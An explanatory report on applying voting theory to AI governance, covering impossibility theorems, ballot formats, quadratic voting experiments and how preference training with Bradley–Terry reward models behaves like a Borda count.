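# Deep voting and collective decision mechanisms for governing AI systems

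## The basics of voting theory and of how AI models are shaped

Social choice theory is the study of how a group whose members want different things can reach one decision. It took shape in eighteenth-century France, in arguments about elections and juries. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence because a few companies decide how widely used AI systems behave. Deep voting is the branch of this work in which a neural network takes in everyone's ballots and outputs a winner. The network learns to do this either from examples of elections or from axioms, which are properties a voting method should have, stated precisely enough to prove or test.

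Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a city should move money from its police to social services, and the wording shows that the user hopes for a yes. The chatbot could agree, argue the opposite, or give each side a short paragraph. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write all three kinds of answer on 20 contested issues, and asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate them. The two-paragraph answer did well with both camps, whose approval of it differed by less than 5% on average. But people approved somewhat more of an answer that took their own side, so many would presumably have put a one-sided answer first if they had ranked the answers instead of rating them.

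OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about a thousand people living in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four answers to a prompt, for between 5 and 20 prompts. About 80% of the time, their rankings agreed with those that a model derived from OpenAI's written rules. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model used the rankings to propose changes to the rules, rather than counting them as votes, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes after an internal review. The company also conceded that on some questions no single default would satisfy everyone. A voting method would have to choose between conflicting preferences on those questions.

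### Counting the ballots

A preference profile is the list of all voters' stated preferences over the same options. Here, it contains one ranking of the draft answers per person. A voting rule is a function that takes a preference profile and returns a winning option, or a set of options if there is a tie. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, such a function is determined only by which profiles lead to which results, not by the steps used to get there, so a neural network can be a voting rule. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) encode the profile as a list of numbers, which the network turns into another list that marks the winners.

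Three voters choosing between two options can fill in their ballots in eight ways, and for each of the eight a rule can return the first option, the second or a tie. That makes 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, most of them absurd. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of ballots, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond positively to votes, meaning that a voter who switches to an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour. There is still an argument for giving extra weight to people who have more at stake, but otherwise the serious difficulties arise only with three or more options.

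In this example, four draft answers to the police question compete. Answer A argues for moving the money. Answer B gives each side a paragraph. Answer C lists figures on crime and spending and takes no view. Answer D is the same as B, but with a long preamble about how sensitive the subject is. The numbers in the table come from a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, with the answers replacing its candidates.

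| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
| 7 | B | D | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |

Plurality, the most widely used rule, counts only first places. It elects A with 8 votes, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot and elects the option with the highest total, which is B. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here it is C, which beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7.

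| Answer | First places | Borda points | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 44 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 38 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Few people would defend A here. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began the dispute over choices like the one between B and C in the eighteenth century, and voting theorists still disagree. C wins more head-to-head contests, but it beats B by a single vote, while B beats D by 21 to 0. This helps B under the Borda count, which takes the size of each victory into account. Other rules also disagree. The Copeland rule elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, so it picks C. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one option has a majority. On these ballots it eliminates D, then C, and B wins.

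### When majorities go in a circle

Condorcet also found, in 1785, that there may be no Condorcet winner. For example, without D, three equal groups of voters might rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the voters then prefer A to B (the first and third groups), two thirds prefer B to C (the first and second), and two thirds prefer C to A (the second and third). Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer the chatbot gives, two thirds of the voters would prefer a particular other answer.

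A committee that votes on two options at a time will still get a result, but that is arguably worse, because whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the winner. If the committee first puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins. The Borda count does not help, because it returns a three-way tie.

Cycles like this are not necessarily common. If every possible profile were equally likely, cycles would become more frequent with more voters and options, and would be probable in a large electorate. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in which even small systematic departures from equal likelihood make cycles much rarer.

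### Two impossibility theorems

One might hope that the circle is a defect of pairwise voting and that a cleverer method would avoid it. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method will have some such defect. His theorem concerns methods that return a collective ranking of all the options, possibly with ties, and not just a winner. With at least two voters (but finitely many) and at least three options, no such method meets all five of these conditions:

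- Universal domain: the method gives a result for every logically possible profile of complete and consistent individual rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always itself a complete and consistent ranking, so never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x strictly above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the result orders x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
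- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile, whatever the others want.

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering. The Borda count always gives a ranking but violates independence, as the 21 ballots show. Suppose the 13 voters who placed D above A all move D, which nobody put first, to the bottom. Seven of them had D below B but above C, so C gains a point from each. B led C by 44 points to 38, but C now leads by 45 to 44, even though nobody has changed their mind about B and C.

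It is debatable whether that is a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the case made by critics of the independence condition, who reply that an option on the ballot is relevant because where people rank it is evidence of how much they like the others. Their reply is weaker when someone can create options at will, as a language model can by producing thousands of padded copies of an answer. D is just a padded version of B, and without it the Borda count would have elected C by 24 points to 23.

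Arrow's theorem shows that no method has all five properties for every profile. Groups can still make decisions, but anyone who picks a method also chooses which property to give up, or for which profiles to give it up. The political scientist William Riker read the theorem as a proof that government by the popular will is incoherent. The economist Amartya Sen drew the milder lesson that rankings alone carry too little information for a good decision. Sen's reading seems more useful for AI, because developers can ask people for more than rankings.

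The second theorem is about honesty. A rule is strategyproof if no voter, in any profile, can get a winner they strictly prefer by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no rule can be strategyproof and also do the following:

- accept every logically possible profile of rankings;
- always return exactly one winner;
- leave at least three options with some chance of winning, in the sense that each wins in some profile;
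- have no dictator, meaning no voter who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

Suppose three voters rank four answers under the Borda count. One ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If the first voter falsely ranks B last, B falls to 6 points and A wins. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people.

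The theorem guarantees only that a voter can gain by lying in some profile. The voter in the example had to know how the other two would vote, which is easy in a committee of three and hard among a thousand strangers. For some rules, finding a lie that helps can also be computationally intractable. Both obstacles are smaller for a voter with good polling and a fast computer.

### Ways round the theorems

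Both theorems apply to rules that must handle every possible combination of preferences, but preferences often have more structure than that. For example, suppose voters are deciding how readily a chatbot should refuse requests about weapons, and the options lie on a line from "nearly always" to "hardly ever". If each voter has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side, the profile is single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, no cycle can occur and the middle voter's favourite point is a Condorcet winner. Choosing that point is also strategyproof. A voter who wants fewer refusals than the middle voter can change the result only by claiming to want more refusals than the middle voter does, which moves the result further from what they want.

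If ballots are single-peaked, then among any three options, the one in the middle of the line never comes last on anybody's ballot. In the three-group cycle, each answer comes last for a third of the voters, so no ordering of the answers along a line makes the ballots single-peaked. Ballots on contested answers may well not be single-peaked either, because people judge those answers on several things at once, such as accuracy, tone and whose side they take. Discussion could lead people to see a question along one dimension. Evidence from deliberative polls, which record opinions before and after a group talks, is consistent with that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for more empirical work.

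Limiting the ballot to two options also makes majority rule strategyproof, as May's theorem would suggest, but it shifts the power to whoever chooses those options.

Another way out is to draw one ballot at random and let its first choice win. Voters never gain by lying, because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and if it is drawn, its first choice wins. Adopting the drawn ballot's whole ranking avoids Arrow's theorem in much the same way. The result is always a proper ranking, it respects unanimity, the probability that x ranks above y depends only on how many people put x above y, and nobody is a dictator in advance. The drawback is that an opinion held by one person in a hundred has a one in a hundred chance of winning, which would be alarming in a national election. A chatbot answers the same question many thousands of times, so it could draw a new ballot for each user and give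 answers in proportion to their support. That is less strange, but about one user in a hundred would still get an answer that the other 99% of voters might find repellent.

Sen suggested richer ballots. If voters grade each option, say from "terrible" to "excellent", ranking the options by median grade meets all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd. Independence holds because an option's median grade doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the other options. But the grades must mean the same thing to every voter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people may have very different thresholds for "good", grades contain no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. Sen found that numerical measures of benefit likewise help only if one person's units are comparable with another's. Stray and colleagues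 make this kind of assumption in their approval scores, which treat "agree" on a five-point scale as the same amount of approval from either side of an issue.

Having voters rate candidates does not prevent strategic voting. Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers ballots of any form. It shows that if a voting method does not use chance and has three or more possible outcomes, either one voter is a dictator or the best ballot to cast sometimes depends on how others vote. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade candidates from 0 to 4, and A leads C by an average of 2.6 to 2.4. One voter honestly gives A a 2 and C a 3. By changing these grades to 1 and 4, that voter reverses the two averages and C wins.

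### How a language model gets its behaviour

To govern a chatbot, a vote has to change how the chatbot behaves. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next fragment. Its behavior depends on its weights, the very large set of adjustable numbers inside it. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing, compare its prediction at each point with the fragment that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This produces a model that can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Given the police question, it might write a campaign leaflet or an angry forum reply, because its training data contained both.

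Developers then train the model further to favour some continuations over others. One way is preference training, which uses people's choices between pairs of answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) calls its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the "de facto cornerstone" of this phase. First, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers by how much it predicts people will prefer them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. Either way, training combines many people's conflicting choices into one set of weights, so it acts as a voting rule whether or not anyone chose one. Under common assumptions, that rule resembles the Borda count.

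The other main tool is a written set of principles, such as rules or values, that a model is trained to follow. People or another model judge draft answers against the principles, and those judgments become training material. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the company's document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and as a public text that outsiders can criticise. Written principles are attractive to voters, who can read a sentence and object to it but can't do the same with a model's weights.

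Votes could also enter at other points. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify decisions suited to collective input at every stage, from whether to build a system for a given use, through the choice of data, labels and training objectives, to adjustments while it runs. They also insist on a wide electorate, defining a stakeholder as anyone a system affects, including the general public.

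After training, developers usually stop changing the model's weights and release it. In a chat, the model writes one answer and stops. As an agent, it works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search, a file edit or a message to somebody. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Each turn can take a few seconds, and a person may look at the outcome only at the end, if at all.

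Two problems recur throughout the rest of this report. The first is choosing a voting rule, since no rule has every desirable property. The second is voting fast enough, because a vote by a thousand people takes days or weeks, while an AI agent can act many times in a minute.

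## Who votes, on what, and with what kind of ballot

Every voting rule starts from a preference profile, so somebody first has to decide who is in the profile, what they are voting on and what they can put on the ballot. Bachmann and colleagues offer a notation for these choices. They treat an AI system as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is the input, such as a user's question, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. One example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions (P₁), parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements (P₂), and eight institutions each want their own agenda to be prominent (P₃ to P₁₀). A student asks what to study if they like playing and thinking about video games (X), and the chatbot lists the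 country's top three computer science degrees (Y).

For a given question X, the function f is a voting rule, the possible replies are the options, and the Ps together form the preference profile. Most current systems are very poor voting rules because their replies don't depend on the Ps. The developer is not one of the n stakeholders, since it chooses f.

Nobody can rank every possible reply, so in practice each P would have to be something short, such as a paragraph of instructions or a set of labelled comparisons. A reward model or similar tool would then have to infer from this which of two replies the stakeholder prefers.

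### Which decisions suit which vote

Bachmann and colleagues match many of the decisions in building and running an AI system to types of vote that social choice theorists have studied.

| Decision | What people vote on | Type of vote |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Which measures the system must pass | Multi-winner vote |
| Authorising a use | The pass mark on each measure | Median |
| Training data | The share of each type of data, and types to exclude | Portioning, which divides a whole into shares |
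| Labels | The right label for each item | Plurality, or keeping the whole spread of labels |
| Architecture | One design among those able to do the task | Single-winner vote, or vetoes |
| Alignment | Which written principles to adopt | Multi-winner vote |
| Behaviour at runtime | The mix of sources the system consults | Portioning, settled in advance |

Medians suit pass marks because one extreme ballot can't move them far. Suppose five stakeholders would accept error rates of at most 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20% in software that screens job applications. The median is 3% and the mean is 6.2%. If the last stakeholder says 90% instead, the mean rises to 20.2% but the median stays at 3%.

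A multi-winner vote picks a fixed number of options, and the voting rule determines whether minorities get any of them. Suppose voters must choose three measures, and 60% approve three measures of accuracy while the other 40% approve three measures of bias. Taking the three most approved measures would select only measures of accuracy. A proportional rule would pick two measures of accuracy and one of bias. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method that chooses measures and pass marks together and guarantees fairness.

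Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can easily cite technical requirements to dismiss public opinion about a system's architecture, though the public may still care about consequences such as energy use. They also think complex votes are usually infeasible while the system is running, so people would have to vote beforehand on principles that the system then applies.

### Turning an axiom into a measurement

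Participation is the axiom that nobody should do worse by voting. In the notation above, stakeholder i must like f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) at least as much as the output the system would give without Pᵢ. Some voting rules break this axiom, and nobody can realistically prove that a large neural network satisfies it. Bachmann and colleagues therefore propose counting violations.

A tester collects test cases, each with an input and a full set of stated preferences, and runs the system on them. For each stakeholder in each case, the tester then removes that stakeholder's preferences, runs the system again, and checks whether the stakeholder prefers the new output. With 200 test cases and ten stakeholders, there are 2,000 checks. If the stakeholder prefers the new output in 60 of them, the violation rate is 3%.

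Unanimity is harder to test because it concerns every pair of possible outputs. A practical substitute is to compare the system's output with the one it produces without any stakeholder input. If every stakeholder prefers the second output, consulting them has made the result worse.

Violation rates depend heavily on the test cases, so Bachmann and colleagues call for shared benchmarks. Language models can also answer the same question differently on two runs, so some apparent violations will be due to chance, and testers would need to rerun unchanged cases to see how many. A low violation rate is good news only if the output responds to preferences, because a system that ignores everyone's vote never violates participation.

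### Who gets a vote

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the design of any such system into three questions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Bachmann and colleagues leave standing open, saying only that it will depend on the setting.

A company can most easily reach an electorate of its own users, but other people often have a stake too. If a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, the people who breathe its fumes have no say. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. Some users also take part more than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

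Citizens are a more familiar electorate, with existing voter rolls and parliaments. But people in many countries can use the same chatbot, and elections exclude children, when about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to set the principles that govern AI behaviour.

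A third answer is to include everyone the system affects. *The Right to AI* (2025) defends this with the democratic principle that people should have input into decisions that affect them, and points to AI's influence on loans, university admissions and political content. The principle is attractive, but it is unclear how far it extends. Baum asks whether it covers future generations, animals and perhaps AI systems, which could outvote everyone else because they are easy to copy. Someone would have to vote on behalf of people who don't exist yet, and that person's guesses about what they would want could decide the result.

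Asking everyone is impractical. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing a representative sample, letting stakeholders elect representatives, or letting them delegate their votes to people they trust. A random sample of 1,000 people usually measures support for an option to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a million or a billion. However, a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population would average only one member in such a sample, and the sample becomes less random when people decline to take part. Anthropic used a representative sample of about a thousand Americans in a 2023 exercise. Much of the published work on preference training has instead relied on crowdworkers from services such as Mechanical Turk.

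One could also leave the decision to experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that preference training and written principles can draw on either experts' judgments or the public's. Using human feedback therefore does not by itself make a company's model democratic.

Someone has to choose the electorate before the first vote. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which came about when men voted for it, and concludes that designers cannot avoid ethical decisions by handing them to society. That seems right, but it isn't a strong reason to give up on voting. Baum accepts that a vote can reduce how much designers impose their own views, and later votes can change the electorate. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each group gets.

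### What each ballot records and loses

Preferences are hard to measure because people don't have one fixed set of them. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied this person's driving would speed, while one that asked them how it should drive might save energy. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that someone could manipulate people's values before anyone measures them.

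The form of the ballot can affect the result even when people are judging only two chatbot answers. In an experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two methods gave inconsistent results in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people notice different qualities when they see answers side by side. Ties may explain some of the inconsistency, since two answers can easily get the same score on a seven-point scale.

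Conitzer and colleagues want ballots that are natural to fill in, informative about people's values, and usable in training. A text box meets the first two conditions but was hard to use in training when they wrote. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be natural and usable, but would reveal nothing about their values.

| Ballot | Records | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers a person prefers | How strongly, and why |
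| Approval | Which answers a person accepts | Any order among the accepted answers |
| Ranking | A full order | The size of the gaps |
| Rating | A score for each answer | A scale that means the same to everyone |
| Free text | Reasons, conditions and new ideas | A form that a voting rule can count |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that most preference-training methods use only the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Populations with different preferences can produce identical shares. If half of a population ranks three answers A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a population where all six possible rankings are equally common, even though a third of that population puts B last and nobody in the first does. Real data contain even less information, because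 a small group of people compares a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Standard methods also treat disagreement as noise around a single correct answer.

Approval ballots take much less effort than full rankings, according to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), but they only let voters approve or not approve each answer. An answer that someone barely tolerates gets the same tick as their favourite, which would help a compromise such as the two-paragraph answer to the police question.

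*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that free-text feedback gives much more detail than a stated preference, but takes people about three times as long and is hard to build into training. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn comments into a partial ranking. The model's mistakes or biases in interpreting the ballots could then change the result.

Other evidence on ballots comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Ranking many options is tiring, and *Participatory Budgeting* (2020) notes that Cambridge, USA, had 20 projects on its 2018 ballot. In a survey in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), 75% of respondents preferred cumulative voting, in which voters spread a fixed number of points over the options, and 19% preferred ranking. But *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), which compared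 six formats, found that too much freedom can overwhelm voters. The ballots people prefer also may not be the ones that lead to the best decisions.

Distortion measures how much benefit can be lost because ballots leave out information about voters' preferences. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) defines it for ballots as the highest total benefit possible with full knowledge of those preferences, divided by the highest possible with only the ballots to go on. Suppose 51 voters get 6 units of benefit from option A and 5 from B, while 49 voters get nothing from A and 10 from B. Rankings show only that A wins by 51 to 49. A's total benefit is 306 and B's is 745, so electing A gives up more than half of the possible benefit. This assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's.

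### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is meant to record how strongly people feel. Each voter gets a budget of credits to spend across several issues. Casting k votes on an issue costs k² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) defines an issue's effective votes as the sum of the square roots of the credits each person spends on it.

Suppose a voter has 100 credits to spend on two issues, and their stakes in the issues are in the ratio 3 to 4. If each extra vote is equally likely to matter on either issue, their best plan is to cast 6 votes on the first (36 credits) and 8 on the second (64 credits), which matches the ratio. If every vote cost one credit, their best plan would be to spend all 100 on the second issue, and the ballot would not show that they cared about the first. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes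 the argument that rising prices lead voters to reveal how much they care, but notes that it relies on a particular model of rational voters.

The method can help a minority that cares a great deal. *Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, cites the outcry when an app that describes pictures to blind people stopped describing pictures that contained human shapes and faces. Suppose that policy is one of several issues put to a vote. Ten blind users each spend 81 credits to restore the descriptions, and 80 sighted users with mild worries about privacy each spend 1 credit to oppose restoring them.

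| Method | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 10 | 80 |
| Quadratic voting | 90 | 80 |
| One credit, one vote | 810 | 80 |

Quadratic voting therefore gives strong feelings more weight than an ordinary vote does, and less weight than cumulative voting does.

Some versions of quadratic voting let people buy votes with money, which favours the rich. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) analyses a version that removes this advantage by giving everyone the same number of credits. But a fixed budget shows only how much a person cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot, so someone who cares deeply about all of them has no more credits than someone who hardly cares about any. If there is a single yes-or-no issue and leftover credits are worthless, everyone might as well spend all their credits, and the result is the same as an ordinary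 majority vote. The method also relies on keeping out fake voters, since 100 accounts with one credit each can cast 100 votes, while one account with 100 credits can cast ten.

### The Inclusive.AI experiments

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tried quadratic voting on a question about AI, using a platform called Inclusive.AI. They paid 114 US internet users $30 each to participate. All the participants already used generative AI, half were Democrats, and none was older than 54. The participants read GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, then discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, and had 48 hours to vote on how to improve such descriptions.

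The platform randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions, with 27 to 30 people in each. Two conditions used quadratic voting and two used weighted voting, in which people divide their voting power among the options without the quadratic cost. For each voting method, one condition gave everyone the same number of tokens, and the other gave 20% of participants 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. The table shows the average share of their own tokens that participants gave to each option. The published averages don't quite add up to 100%.

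| Condition | No change | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Analysis of emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

"More specific facts" came first in all four conditions. Its share was ten points lower under quadratic voting when power was unequal, but with so few people and such varied ballots, that gap could easily be chance. The averages also count every participant equally, regardless of how many tokens they held, so they show what people wanted rather than the final tally under each method. They give little support to the paper's claim that voting methods significantly influence outcomes.

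Participants also rated the process on a five-point scale. Average satisfaction was between 3.9 and 4.2 in every condition, and was highest for quadratic voting with unequal power. Quadratic voting and equal tokens each reduced worry about unexpected outcomes by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Equal tokens also raised ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points. That last result is hard to interpret because one of the statements about political equality, that wealthy individuals have no more political influence than ordinary citizens, is about society rather than the vote. The statement appears in the appendix to the preprint of *Aligning AI with Public Values*. The researchers adapted their questions from Varieties of Democracy, a project that measures how democratic countries are.

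Sharma and colleagues also write that quadratic voting gave marginalised voices significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment could not test this because it had no one-person-one-vote condition. It compared quadratic voting with weighted voting, which does even less to limit the influence of people who put all their tokens on one option.

The earlier experiment by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues used the same four conditions with 183 people, including blind people and people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. They voted on how an image generator should handle stereotypes, after seeing its picture of a nurse helping a CEO. Among the 102 people in the first round, the voting method seemed to affect how they divided their tokens (p = 0.022). Quadratic voters gave about 11 percentage points less to an option that would have used more information about the user.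 But the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for an interaction between voting method and voting power. Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than the alternative but scored it lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties.

In both experiments, some participants doubted that developers would act on the result. The study of the debate clip, which OpenAI funded, calls for government guidelines and audits to make sure that companies act on such results.

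## Training on human preferences as a voting rule

Preference training acts as a voting rule, and the usual version resembles the Borda count. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) identify the loss function, the formula that training minimises, as the voting rule. This formula combines people's preferences in a particular way even when designers mean to stay neutral.

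### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model gives every answer a score, written r. To learn scores from comparisons, developers need a formula that links the two. Most use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

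Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimizing the total penalty across all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))), which is small when the winner's score is far above the loser's and large when it is far below it.

The formula suits one person who is sometimes unsure. If that person picks a over b 73% of the time, they probably like a somewhat better. In a crowd, the same 73% could mean that 73 people in 100 are certain they prefer a and the other 27 are certain they prefer b. Developers usually train the reward model on pooled comparisons that don't identify who made them, so it can't distinguish the two cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab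 and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted scores as those of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose 55 people rank three answers A, B, C and another 45 rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, because it beats both B and C by 55 to 45. The Borda count elects B, with 145 points to A's 110 and C's 45.

Now suppose developers have these people compare each pair equally often, and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the pooled results. The best fit gives B a score of 0.53, A a score of 0 and C a score of −0.99, so the reward model agrees with Borda. Its predictions for the individual pairs are poor:

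| Pair | Share who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predicted average win rates, however, are exactly right. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, an average of 72.5%. The scores predict 63% and 82%, which also average 72.5%. The actual and predicted averages also match for A, at 55%, and for C, at 22.5%.

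At the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. If training raises an answer's score slightly, the total penalty changes in proportion to the predicted rate minus the actual rate, and at the best fit no small change can reduce the penalty. The predicted rate rises with the score along the same curve for every answer, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. With evenly sampled pairs, the average win rate is the Borda count divided by a constant (200 in this example).

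Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for pooled data with hidden context. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, which real reward models can't do.

B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, though critics reply that it favours bland ones. B's win is harder to defend given that it depends on the presence of C, which everyone ranks below B. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. The result also depends on how often C appears. If developers draw answers at random to make up the pairs, B wins when C makes up more than a tenth of the draws, and A wins when it makes up less. Whoever supplies the answers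 for comparison can therefore influence which one wins, much as a committee chair can influence a vote by setting the agenda.

A language model usually supplies the answers being compared, and many are often near-copies, like the padded answer D in the police example. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other supplied answer. Near-copies then share the weight of one region. The weights depend on how closeness is measured, and somebody has to choose that measure.

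Many developers also ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the fitted ranking into a Copeland ranking, which is based on head-to-head wins. In the example, this step would change the winner to A, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

Conitzer and colleagues regard such hidden aggregation as opaque or flawed, and argue that developers should use social choice theory to design it deliberately. They expect wider input to make systems fairer and more acceptable to the public, and to improve feedback on factual questions because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. But the theory does not single out one rule. In their example, 23 people rank three answers: 4 choose A-B-C, 4 choose A-C-B, 9 choose B-C-A, 4 choose C-A-B and 2 choose C-B-A. The Borda count elects C and instant runoff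 elects A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which elects B.

### What pooling does to strong preferences

Average win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. If 80 students each lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20 each gain 50, including it gives a net gain of 920 units. But the students would vote against it 80 to 20, so the reward model learns to give answers that include it a lower score.

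Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when people differ from the average in much the same way for every answer. The researchers also point out that giving less weight to the most extreme preferences can be good, because the people who hold them may want something dangerous.

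Their experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons, and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
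|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The conflict here is between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, but the reward model has no information about which instructions applied, so the effect is the same. To remedy this, the researchers trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer. An answer that does well in some comparisons and badly in others gets a wide range. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%.

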